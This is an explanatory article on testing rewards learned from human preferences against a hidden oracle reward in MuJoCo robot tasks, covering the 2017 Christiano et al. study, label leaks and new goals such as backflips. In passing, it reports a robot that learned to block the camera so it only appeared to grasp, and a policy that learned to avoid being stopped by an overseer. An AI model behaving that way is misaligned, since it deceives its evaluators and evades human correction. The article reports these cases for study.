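# Testing learned reward functions against a hidden oracle reward: new task goals in MuJoCo

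## How a reward can be hidden from the learner and still be used to test it

In reward learning, a program infers from human feedback what a person wants an artificial agent to do. The program learns a reward function, usually a neural network, that gives each thing the agent does a number, with higher numbers for better behavior. The agent then trains on those numbers. Researchers use this method when nobody can write a good reward by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg.

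A learned reward is also hard to test if nobody can write down the right one, because there is nothing to compare it with. So experimenters usually choose a task for which somebody has already written a reward function. They hide this function, called the *oracle reward*, from the learner, let the learner work from feedback alone, and then use the oracle reward to score the result. They commonly do this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a handful of standard robots.

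### Agent, reward and policy

The setting is reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the standard terms. At each step the *agent* observes a *state* (for a robot, the angles and speeds of its parts) and picks an *action* (the torques at its joints). The environment moves to a new state, and the *reward* function $R(s,a)$ returns a number for that step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions. Its *return* is the total reward along a run $\tau$ of $H$ steps:

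$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with $\gamma = 0.995$. Experimenters commonly report scores as the sum of rewards without the discount.

Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The reward function therefore defines what the robot should do, which the robot's body and the physics leave open. Changing only the reward function makes the same training produce different behaviour.

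### MuJoCo and its standard robots

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) takes a description of a body and the forces at its joints and computes where every part will be a moment later. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, Roboti LLC first developed it, and Google DeepMind acquired it, made it free in October 2021 and opened the source code in May 2022.

MuJoCo itself sets no task. The tasks, and with them the *default rewards*, come from a layer of code on top, which many researchers take from Gymnasium, a library of ready-made environments. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* describes the robot that will serve as the example here: a flat, two-dimensional runner with nine body parts, which the policy drives through six torques. Its default reward at each step is

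$$r = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance the robot moved forward during the step, $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds and $a$ is the list of six torques, each between −1 and 1. The penalty on torque can therefore never exceed 0.6 per step. A cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second earns between 4.4 and 5, nearly all of it for speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.

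Gymnasium's documentation for *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Reacher* gives the corresponding formulas for four other common robots.

| Robot | Body | Default reward per step | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Two legs, six driven joints | Forward speed − 0.1‖a‖² | Nothing |
| Hopper | One leg, three joints | 1 + forward speed − 0.001‖a‖² | Torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted 0.2 radians or more |
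| Walker2D | Two legs, six joints | 1 + forward speed − 0.001‖a‖² | Torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted more than 1 radian |
| Ant | Four legs, eight joints | 1 + forward speed − 0.5‖a‖² − a penalty on contact forces | Torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Reacher | Arm with two joints | −(distance from fingertip to target) − 0.1‖a‖² | Nothing (episodes last 50 steps) |

The 1 in the middle rows is a bonus for each step on which the robot has not fallen over. Reacher's reward depends on where the fingertip is, while the goal in the other tasks is to run. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave all their locomotion tasks the same goal of moving forward as quickly as possible. Their half-cheetah had a torque penalty of 0.05, half of Gymnasium's, and their walker had no bonus for staying up. These defaults are conventions that some people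 chose and others later adjusted.

The last column of the table matters because ending an episode when the robot falls gives the learner a hint, separate from the feedback, that falling is bad. This is a *leak*, and Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The most common form of feedback is a choice between two short clips. In the 2017 design, a teacher watches two *segments*, each showing one to two seconds of the robot's behaviour, and picks the better one. A segment $\sigma$ is a sequence of $k$ observations and actions, $((o_0,a_0),\ldots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1}))$. The teacher may also declare a tie or skip the pair, and skipped pairs are left out of the data.

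To turn choices into a reward function, the method needs a link between the two. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers segment 1 is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

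The predicted probability that clip 1 is preferred is the exponential of its total learned reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for both clips. Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, while a lead of 1 for clip 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 5 gives 0.99. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' points to predict who wins.

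Fitting the network then means making the teacher's actual choices look likely. The loss is the cross-entropy between predictions and labels:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

For each labelled pair, $p$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1. The label $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose clip 1, 0 if the teacher chose clip 2, and one half for a tie. If the network gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.88, that pair adds 0.13 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a confident mistake, such as a probability of 0.05, adds 3.0.

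This process runs in a loop. The agent trains on the current $\hat r$ and produces new behaviour, the teacher compares clips of that behaviour, and the network updates $\hat r$ to fit these comparisons. The agent then continues training with the updated reward.

Comparisons do not fully determine the learned reward. Adding 10 to it at every step raises both sums equally, so no prediction changes. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescale $\hat r$ to an average of zero and a constant spread before the agent trains on it. The scale can also be undetermined. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that scaling a reward up pushes the predicted choices towards certainty, so ever larger rewards are compatible with a perfectly consistent teacher. When there are few comparisons, many different functions fit them. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning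 from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) describes learned rewards that get the totals for the clips right but assign credit to the wrong steps within them. The usual test therefore looks at the behaviour that the learned reward produces, because the difference between the learned and oracle rewards is not a reliable measure of error.

A person can also give feedback by demonstrating the behaviour or by scoring each clip. Demonstrating is hard when the robot has many joints and is shaped nothing like a human. Users find scoring harder than comparing clips, as Hejna and Sadigh note in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022).

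### Three jobs for one function

In a typical experiment the oracle reward does three separate things, and it helps to keep them apart.

A short program called the *simulated teacher* answers the learner's questions in place of a person. It adds up the oracle reward over each clip and reports which sum is larger. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes synthetic labels from an oracle reward as the standard approach, because experiments with people are costly. The human contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds to answer an average question, while a program answers immediately. The program is also perfectly consistent, unless the experimenter deliberately adds mistakes.

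Once the agent has trained on the learned reward, the experimenter scores it by running it for some episodes and adding up the oracle reward. This total is the *oracle return*.

The experimenter also uses the oracle reward to train a comparison agent, because an oracle return of 4,000 means little by itself. This agent has the same robot and the same kind of training algorithm, but it learns directly from the oracle reward. Dividing the feedback-trained agent's oracle return by the comparison agent's gives the *normalised return*, where 1 means that the two agents did equally well. Some of the 2017 agents scored above 1, which is possible because training seldom finds the best possible policy.

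Verma and Metcalf use the hand-coded rewards of their benchmark tasks for all three purposes. Terminology in the literature varies more than the practice does. Christiano and colleagues call the program that answers questions the "synthetic oracle". Hejna and Sadigh use "oracle" for the performance of the comparison agent, and Kaufmann and colleagues use it for any source of labels, including a human.

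The reward function runs in the same program as everything else, so the experimenter has to block the learner's access to it. A Gymnasium environment returns a reward at every step, along with a record named "info" that lists the individual reward terms and the robot's position. The learner must receive neither. It receives only one label per pair of clips. At HalfCheetah's 20 steps per second, two 1.5-second clips contain 60 rewards, and the learner is told only which clip's 30 rewards had the larger sum.

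### Which gap the test measures

Suppose a person wants HalfCheetah to trot along at a steady 2 metres per second. What the person has in mind is the *intended goal*. An experimenter writes it down as a formula, minus the absolute difference between the robot's speed $v$ and 2:

$$r_{\text{oracle}} = -\,|v-2|$$

That is the oracle reward. The network that comes out of the comparisons is the *learned reward*.

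The learned reward may fail to match the oracle formula, and the formula may fail to match what the person meant. The experiment measures the first mismatch and assumes the second doesn't occur. A cheetah that slides along on its back at exactly 2 metres per second gets a perfect score of 0 at every step, even though it isn't trotting. The simulated teacher will favour clips of this sliding, training on those preferences will give it a high learned reward, and the final score will be excellent. No number in the experiment can reveal the problem, because the same formula produced both the labels and the final score.

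Christiano and colleagues' quantitative test relies on the assumption that a reward function $r$ generates the teacher's preferences, in which case a successful agent should collect a high total of $r$. This assumption holds by construction for a simulated teacher, but it may not hold for people. For example, the default MuJoCo rewards penalise large torques. The experimenters recognised that a person watching a clip cannot see torque, which made the formula a poor stand-in for human preferences, so they removed the penalty. They also observe that the method is practically useful where no reward function exists, and there the only remaining check is for a person to watch the agent and judge. The oracle test therefore gives clean numbers only on tasks that did not need reward learning. I see this less as a flaw than as a necessary limitation of having a numerical score.

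### Working through the 2 m/s goal

For example, two very short segments might have three steps each. In segment A, the cheetah moves at 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 metres per second. In segment B, it moves at 3 metres per second at every step.

| | Speeds (m/s) | Oracle reward, summed | Speed, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | −0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = −1.0 | 6 |
| Segment B | 3, 3, 3 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3.0 | 9 |

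The simulated teacher picks A. Put the oracle sums into the Bradley-Terry formula and the probability for A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. (A teacher that always reports the larger sum picks A every time; one that draws its answers at random from the formula picks it 88 times in 100. On clips of realistic length the distinction nearly vanishes. Repeat both patterns ten times, for 30 steps, and the lead grows from 2 to 20.)

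The default reward, leaving out its small torque penalty, ranks the pair the other way, with 9 for B and 6 for A. A learned reward equal to speed would give A a probability of 0.05, and this pair would add 3.05 to its loss. A learned reward equal to the oracle would add 0.13. A constant reward would add 0.69, which is still less than speed would add.

Over a whole episode the disagreement becomes very visible. Again without the torque penalty, and ignoring the time the robot needs to pick up speed:

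| Behaviour for 1,000 steps | Return under the default reward | Return under the 2 m/s oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | −2,000 |
| Holds 2 m/s | 2,000 | 0 |
| Runs at 10 m/s | 10,000 | −8,000 |

This is why a changed goal tests learning better than the default one. A method that learns only "faster is better" from the comparisons would score well under the default reward, but under the new oracle its agent would score far below a robot that never moves. Researchers have also spent years tuning these robots and training algorithms for the default goal, so a good score there may partly reflect that tuning.

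The new goal is also hard to learn because clips of a slow cheetah can't distinguish it from the default goal. Below 2 metres per second, $-|v-2|$ equals $v-2$, which is speed minus a constant, and the constant cancels when the teacher compares clips of equal length. The teacher therefore labels any pair of slow clips exactly as it would under the default reward. An untrained cheetah barely moves, so most early comparisons are of this kind, and the learned reward will at first favour speed. The agent will speed up and overshoot, and only then will the teacher compare clips from above 2 metres per second and correct the reward, so the method must still be collecting labels at that point.

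The learner at least has the information it needs. Forward speed is one of the 17 numbers in HalfCheetah's default observation, so a network can represent a reward that favours 2 metres per second. The observation omits the robot's position along the track, so a reward that depends only on the current observation could not represent a goal such as "stop ten metres from the start".

Two problems can make a poor result look like a success in such a test. First, when rewards are never positive, a worse agent gets a higher normalised return. If the comparison agent scores −50 and the agent under test scores −100, the ratio is 2. Measuring both scores relative to a robot that stands still, which scores −2000, fixes this and gives $(-100+2000)/(-50+2000)$, or 0.97. Second, training may stop too early. If the cheetah can only manage about 2 metres per second by then, an agent trained simply to run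 fast will score almost perfectly against the 2 m/s oracle. The experimenter can rule this out by training one agent on the default reward for just as long and checking that it runs well above 2 m/s.

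## The 2017 experiment that hid the standard MuJoCo rewards

The modern form of this test comes from Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They withheld the existing rewards for eight simulated robotics tasks from the learner and measured how close it could come to ordinary training using only comparisons. The tasks used the cheetah, hopper, walker, ant and reacher, as well as a swimmer and two carts, one balancing a single pendulum and the other a double pendulum. The researchers included the single pendulum because earlier work on learning from feedback had used tasks of about that difficulty.

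### Scoring by formula and scoring by eye

Sometimes the experimenter knows a reward function $r$ that *generates* the teacher's preferences. Christiano and colleagues define this as

$$\sum_t r(o^1_t,a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t,a^2_t) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$$

The teacher prefers whichever clip has the larger total of $r$, so the oracle return is a fair *quantitative* score. When nobody has a function like $r$, the evaluation is *qualitative*. The experimenter starts with a goal in ordinary language, asks a person to judge clips against it, and shows videos of the result. Christiano and colleagues reserved qualitative evaluation for new behaviours such as backflips.

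Some teachers have preferences that no useful reward function generates. Suppose a teacher prefers a tall walker to a fast one, a fast one to a stable one, and a stable one to a tall one. The first two preferences put the tall walker's total reward at or above the stable walker's, and the third puts it at or below. All three totals must then be equal, so the reward cannot rank the walkers. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) builds this cycle into a version of Walker2D. Such a task has no oracle return to report, so the experimenters instead estimate how far each agent is from an optimal one.

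People scoring by eye can also be fooled. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the public announcement of the work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A formula that read the object's position from the simulator would have detected the failure.

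### Closing the routes around the feedback

The task can reveal its goal even when the reward is withheld. The clearest example is an episode that ends when the robot falls, and a small calculation shows how much that ending can reveal.

Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and outputs 1 at every step. With the 2017 discount factor of 0.995, a hopper that falls after 50 steps gets a return of about 44, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps gets about 199. Training on this constant reward therefore teaches the hopper to stay up. The default Hopper reward adds 1 for each step the robot stays up, so the robot would collect about 1,000 points of oracle return without using any labels. If the constant reward is −1 instead, the hopper does best by falling immediately. When all episodes have the same length, either constant reward gives every behaviour the same return, so the robot learns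 nothing from it.

Christiano and colleagues therefore let the episode continue after a fall and subtracted a penalty while the robot was outside the permitted range. The penalty is part of the oracle reward, so the learner can discover it only through comparisons. Their "true reward" therefore differs slightly from Gym's default, and their scores are not directly comparable with published scores on the standard tasks.

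They applied the same idea to the seven Atari games they tested alongside the robots. The games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended. The images also contained the score, so a network could learn to read the reward off the screen and predict preferences very well without learning anything about the game. To prevent this, they covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro.

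The penalty on large torques posed a different problem. It gave the learner no information in advance, but keeping it would have put information into the simulated labels that no human label could contain. Results with simulated teachers would then have been a poor guide to results with people. Removing the penalty made the comparison between the two fairer, and also made the task easier than the default one.

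*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) measured how badly early episode endings can mislead evaluations. In its two tiny tasks, an agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. The paper tested three implementations of GAIL, a method that trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for fooling it. Two implementations matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task. The third succeeded on the −1 task and failed on the +1 task. Anyone who tested an implementation only on the task where it succeeded would have mistaken its built-in bias for skill.

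*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains where the bias comes from. GAIL implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after an episode ends. A common form of its learned reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the classifier's estimated probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is always positive, so the agent loses reward by ending an episode early, whatever the expert did. Other forms are always negative, so the agent gains by ending an episode early.

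Correcting the bias doesn't remove the leak. According to the documentation of imitation, a library of reward-learning code, it only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally. In some common tasks, including the pole-balancing task CartPole, a learner needs only the sign of the reward. By default, the library won't run the 2017 method on tasks whose episodes vary in length, and under its documentation's guidelines, anyone who overrides the check should disclose the side channel prominently. The benchmarks in *imitation* (2022), the paper on the library, use versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker that never end early. HalfCheetah and Swimmer needed no such change because their episodes already had a fixed length.

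### What recent experiments let the learner see

Ending episodes early still causes problems. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert watches a policy and can stop it. The researchers set the reward for interventions to zero throughout, but the policy still learned to avoid being stopped, because a stop meant losing all the other rewards it could have collected later. This avoidance made its success rate collapse. Their remedy is to end the episode at the stop but have the learning algorithm still count the value of the state that would have come next.

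Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, lists which signals each part of the system may use and when. The agent constructs its own reward from how its prediction errors grow or shrink after an action. On CartPole with the reward hidden, it scored 243 on average over 30 runs, against 9 for an agent whose reward was always zero. But the interface still returns the flag that marks the end of an episode, and the zero-reward control can't show whether this flag helped, because its total reward is zero however long the pole stays up. An agent with a constant reward of 1 would have been a better control, because it learns to balance the pole from the episode endings alone.

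Hiding the flag can also make learning harder, even when the goal isn't hidden. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports tests on Catch, a small game with a paddle and a ball. With A2C, the training algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007 when the experimenters masked the flag but kept the resets. An artificial signal every 29 steps restored it to 0.992. An experimenter who hides the flag from the agent under test should therefore hide it from the comparison agent too. Otherwise, the normalised return will mix the effect of the reward with the effect of the flag.

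The most thorough audit among recent examples comes from outside robotics. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether a personal assistant program can remember a simulated user's hidden preferences. The simulated user may reveal a preference by accepting, rejecting or correcting what the assistant does, but may not announce it. Several filters check the messages during the test. Afterwards the researchers audited nearly 49,000 of the simulated user's sentences, reviewed about 300 of them more closely, and found no leaks. The equivalent record for a MuJoCo experiment would be a short list of the inputs to the reward network, the inputs to the policy, and the conditions that end an episode.

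### Seven hundred labels

With these changes, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher, and with 700 labels from people. They also trained agents directly on the true reward. Each curve averages five runs, except those for human labels, which show one run per task.

Each label compared two segments of 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot. A quarter of the labels came from clips of an untrained policy. After that the teacher answered more and more slowly, at a rate proportional to

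$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far. At 2 million steps the rate is half what it was at the start, and at 4 million a third. To choose the clips, the experimenters trained three reward networks on different random samples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the three networks disagreed most. They also changed the Bradley-Terry formula to assume that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never goes above 0.95, and one careless answer can't distort the reward too much. This assumption suits people. It is false for the simulated teacher, which never makes a mistake.

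With 700 labels, the agents' average scores nearly matched those of agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though their runs were less stable and varied more. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Seven hundred labels carry very little information, at most 700 bits, and cover about 35 minutes of robot footage if no clip appears twice.

### People as teachers

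The human results were nearly as good. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were equivalent to about 350 to 700 simulated ones. A person takes three to five seconds per label, so 700 labels take between 35 minutes and an hour.

What these people were doing matters for how to read the result. Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors written instructions for each task:

| Task | Which clip to prefer |
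|---|---|
| Cheetah, swimmer | The one that moves right as fast as possible |
| Hopper, walker | The one that moves further right; if roughly tied, the one whose centre is higher |
| Ant | The one standing upright, or failing that with its centre higher; if tied, the one moving right faster |
| Reacher | The one with the fingertip closer to the target, with a steady middling distance better than near and then far |
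| Pendulum | The one pointing roughly up |
| Double pendulum | The one with both parts up and the cart near the centre of the track |

Most of these instructions restate the oracle reward in words. The contractors had no goal of their own, so the human runs mainly show that people can apply a written rule to very short clips without too many mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the method can recover a goal that exists only in someone's head. A few details in the instructions do go beyond the reward formula. For example, if Reacher's penalty is simply the distance to the target, a fingertip that stays 10 centimetres away ties with one that spends half the clip at 0 and half at 20, but the instructions break this tie.

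On Ant, the agent trained on human labels clearly outscored the one trained on simulated labels, apparently because the labelers' instructions prioritized standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The human labels therefore taught a somewhat different reward, yet the agent trained on them scored higher on the true one. The extra knowledge reached the learner through the labels, so this isn't a leak, but the Ant score partly measures how well someone wrote the instructions.

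The evidence from human feedback is also limited. Each task was run only once, and training on learned rewards was unstable, so some of the differences between people and the program could be luck. One author gave the feedback for Reacher and Cheetah, and one contractor on Hopper didn't keep to the labelling schedule. On the Atari games, which needed 5,500 human labels each, people often did about as well as a simulated teacher that gave 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this could be due to labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven labelling pace that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. Later studies compared people and programs more systematically.

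### What happened when they removed parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, again with five runs each and 700 simulated labels for the robot tasks.

The most important change was to collect all the labels at the beginning. The learner had just as many labels, but they all described the clumsy movements of an early policy. The network learned only part of the true reward from them, and agents that pursued this partial reward behaved strangely and scored badly on the full one. In the Atari game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The 2 m/s cheetah would have the same problem, because the learner cannot tell from labels on slow clips that going too fast is wrong.

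Collecting labels throughout training helps, but the labels still cover only what the policy happens to do. Freire and colleagues describe how this can fail when the agent first reaches an excellent state. The reward network has no data there, so its prediction is essentially random and probably lower than for some decent state the agent has already visited. Training then steers the agent away, the teacher never sees a clip of the new state, and nothing corrects the prediction. They tested this on a task where only one sequence of ten correct choices earns any reward, and the 2017 method did worse than methods that learn from demonstrations. Of the fixes they tried, having the agent act at random 10% of the time while it collected clips gave the most stable results.

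A low oracle return can therefore occur either because the network cannot learn the reward or because it never received the clips it needed.

In another variant, the simulated teacher reported the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the network learned to predict these totals. Although this gave the learner more information, it worked much less well than comparisons on the robots. Christiano and colleagues think that the totals vary too much in size to be easy to fit, whereas a comparison depends only on which total is larger. Comparing single moments instead of 1.5-second clips also worsened results, and would have needed many more labels to reach the same result. Picking the clips on which the networks disagreed lowered the score on some tasks.

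### When the learned reward beats the oracle

With 1,400 labels, the learner earns more of the true reward than an agent that receives that reward at every step. This looks paradoxical, because the learner's only information about the true reward comes from labels that the simulated teacher generates from that reward alone.

Christiano and colleagues favour *shaping* as the explanation: a reward can be easier to learn from if it rewards useful steps along the way. For example, a hopper that crouches and then leaps has almost no forward speed in the crouch. The true reward therefore gives almost nothing for crouching, and the agent has to work out that crouching leads to speed. The teacher, however, judges whole clips and prefers those with a crouch and a leap, so the network may spread the credit over both movements. The agent is then rewarded for the crouch immediately. Verma and Metcalf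 treat credit for the wrong steps as an error in the learned reward. Such credit does misrepresent the oracle, but it can still make training faster.

People also shape rewards. In Enduro, an agent scores by overtaking other cars, which it rarely does by accident. The human teachers tended to favour any progress towards the next car, and the agent trained on their preferences beat the one trained on the game's own score.

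In the published version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add two less interesting possible explanations: the learned rewards have a different relative scale, and training on them includes a bonus for *entropy*, meaning randomness in the policy's actions. They rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1. Either the rescaling or the bonus could help by itself, whatever the network had learned. Training the comparison agent on the true reward with the same rescaling and bonus would separate these explanations from shaping.

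*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) examined a learned reward that outperformed its oracle. Neither of its two cases is a MuJoCo task. In Timer, an agent loses a point for each step it spends in a treasure zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point for each step it spends there afterward. In a version of Lunar Lander, a craft must spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off and hover in a target zone. Both tasks require the agent to know something about the past, so the reward network had a memory. It learned from the total scores of whole episodes, without comparisons.

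On Lunar Lander, the biggest gain was in hovering. The oracle gave the same reward anywhere in the hover zone. The learned reward was higher in the upper half, where a wobbling craft is less likely to drop out of the bottom. It was slightly negative near the edges of the screen, where the episode ends, and intermediate along a funnel from the pad up to the zone. These are all errors compared with the oracle, but they all look useful for guiding the craft into the zone and keeping it there.

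The comparison wasn't quite even, though. The agents also received the network's memory as an input, while the comparison agents received the true step count, so the better input may explain part of the gain. The Lunar Lander data came from agents trained on the oracle reward, so the learned reward drew on behaviour the oracle had already helped produce. The evaluation focused on the best five of ten Lunar Lander networks, ranked by how closely they matched the oracle.

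*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result. It generated preferences from the numerical rewards of six MuJoCo tasks and trained an agent on those preferences. The agent's progress was noticeably smoother than that of a standard algorithm trained on the rewards themselves. Since the preferences came from the rewards, they can't have added any information about the goal. The benefit must come from the training, and some of it may be due to the different algorithm.

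*PrefMoE* (2026) reports that, on one set of recorded walker data, two rewards learned from preferences produced better agents than the hand-written oracle reward did. The paper suggests that such learned rewards may encode an understanding of behaviour that goes beyond the hand-written one. The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the agents were scored with the oracle reward. A higher score can show that training on a learned reward is a better way to achieve the oracle's goal, but not that the learned reward describes a better goal.

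The comparison agent's score is what one algorithm achieved with the oracle reward in a given number of steps, so it is a useful reference point but not an upper bound. A normalised return near 1 also doesn't mean that the learned reward is accurate. If errors in the reward lower an agent's score by 10% and better shaping then raises the reduced score by 10%, the normalised return is 0.99.

### How simple the hidden rewards were

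The eight rewards were also easy to represent. Christiano and colleagues note that all of them are second-degree polynomials of the network's inputs, and that a simpler method would have been enough for these tasks alone. The published version adds that most are linear. A second-degree polynomial of HalfCheetah's 17 observations and six torques has 300 coefficients, compared with 24 for a linear function. With the torque penalty removed, HalfCheetah's reward is very nearly its forward speed, which is one of the 17 observations.

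In Enduro the experimenters blacked out the speedometer, but the cheetah's observations include its speed, because it can hardly run without that information. To succeed on the default task, the reward network mainly has to find the right number among its inputs and keep relying on it as the robot's behaviour changes. The 700 labels that were enough for this task are therefore a poor guide to how many a more complicated goal would need. Christiano and colleagues still used a neural network with two layers of 64 units, because they wanted the same method to work on behaviours for which they had no formula.

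## Giving MuJoCo robots new goals and writing a reward to score them

Researchers who hide the default reward from the learner still know it themselves, and can use it when they set the learner up. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, tuned two of their method's settings on HalfCheetah and used the best-performing values on all eight standard tasks. This is ordinary practice, but someone teaching a robot a goal that has no formula would have no score to tune against. Testing on a goal chosen after the settings are fixed gives a better idea of how the method would do in real use.

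The default running goals are also unusually easy to learn, because they mostly reward a speed that the robot observes directly. Lindner and colleagues found these tasks very easy for one version of their method, which models the reward as a Gaussian process (a statistical model that predicts a value and how uncertain that prediction is). With a new goal, this built-in help may be useless or even hinder learning.

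### Teaching Hopper to do a backflip

The best-known new goal is the backflip. In their 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper to flip, land upright and repeat, which took less than an hour. They also used 800 comparisons to teach HalfCheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. They used the same settings as in their earlier experiments and gave all the feedback themselves.

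The backflip is very different from Hopper's default goal. The robot could never complete one under the default rules, which end an episode once its torso tilts by about 11 degrees. According to OpenAI, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience while it learned. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to at most 45 minutes of footage, so the person saw only about 1% of that experience.

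The evidence of success is a video, and the people who gave the feedback also judged the result. The video shows that the method can teach a behaviour that is absent from the default task, which no score on that task could show. It doesn't show how often repeated runs would succeed, or whether another method would have learned the flip with fewer labels.

For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. OpenAI published the code, which amounts to

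$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,u)$$

Here $b$ is how fast the torso is rotating backwards, $h$ is its height and $u$ is how fast the robot is travelling backwards. The remaining term, $p$, is the sum of each motor's torque times the speed of its joint, over the three joints, so it is high when the motors are driving the joints hard. Backward rotation earns reward, and the terms in brackets multiply it. A hopper trained on this formula did flip, but OpenAI judged its flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from feedback.

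That verdict compares one hour of feedback with two hours of programming, and it is based on two animations. The programmers might have found a better formula in a third hour. Unlike a video, though, a formula gives later researchers a way to measure results.

### One flip, two scores

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, used a backflip formula to score trained robots. In their method, a person watches a 0.3-second clip from a demonstration video next to a clip of the robot and rates their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learns to predict these ratings, and the robot trains on the predictions. They compared this agent with one trained by the 2017 comparison method and one trained directly on the formula. They scored all three with the formula and also counted by hand how many flips each did in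 eight seconds.

| Training | Human labels | Highest return under the formula | Flips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the formula | None | 19,860 | 2 |
| Comparisons (2017 method) | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Video and similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

The last agent's normalised return is 0.17, which would usually count as a failure, but it did as many flips as the agent trained on the formula.

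Hopper takes 125 steps per second, so one full backward turn adds $2\pi \times 125$, or about 785, to the reward before the multiplier. At Hopper's standing height of 1.25 metres, with the motors idle, the multiplier is about 1.4, so two flips earn roughly 2,200. If the experimenters used the formula that OpenAI published, as seems likely, the top agent's 19,860 for two flips was nine times that amount. Most of its reward therefore came from either a very high multiplier or rocking, because a backward swing with the motors driving hard earns more than the forward swing loses.

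The two scores do not allow a fair comparison of the feedback methods. The demonstration video showed the best run of the agent trained on the formula, so the third agent copied behaviour that the oracle had helped to produce, while the agent trained on comparisons had no such help. The table also gives each method's highest return, which favours methods with erratic results, and a difference of one flip is small.

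Gandhi and colleagues also taught Hopper from a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, using 365 ratings. They published only still frames from this experiment, although the formula could have scored it too.

Their data also show why new behaviours are hard to teach from scratch. They rated 400 clips of a randomly moving hopper against the demonstration and gave a large share the lowest rating. Random movement almost never resembles a backflip, so early feedback mostly gives the learner examples of movements that aren't backflips.

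### Changing where the old behaviour is right

A goal can also be new without requiring any new movement. Because the default tasks were so easy for their Gaussian-process model, Lindner and colleagues built a corridor of 13 cells in MuJoCo, with Swimmer or Ant starting at the left end. One cell is the goal. The hidden reward is proportional to

$$r = \begin{cases} +v_x & \text{before the goal cell}\\ -v_x & \text{past the goal cell}\end{cases}$$

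where $v_x$ is the robot's speed to the right. A learner that concludes "faster to the right is better" will do well at first and then run straight past the goal.

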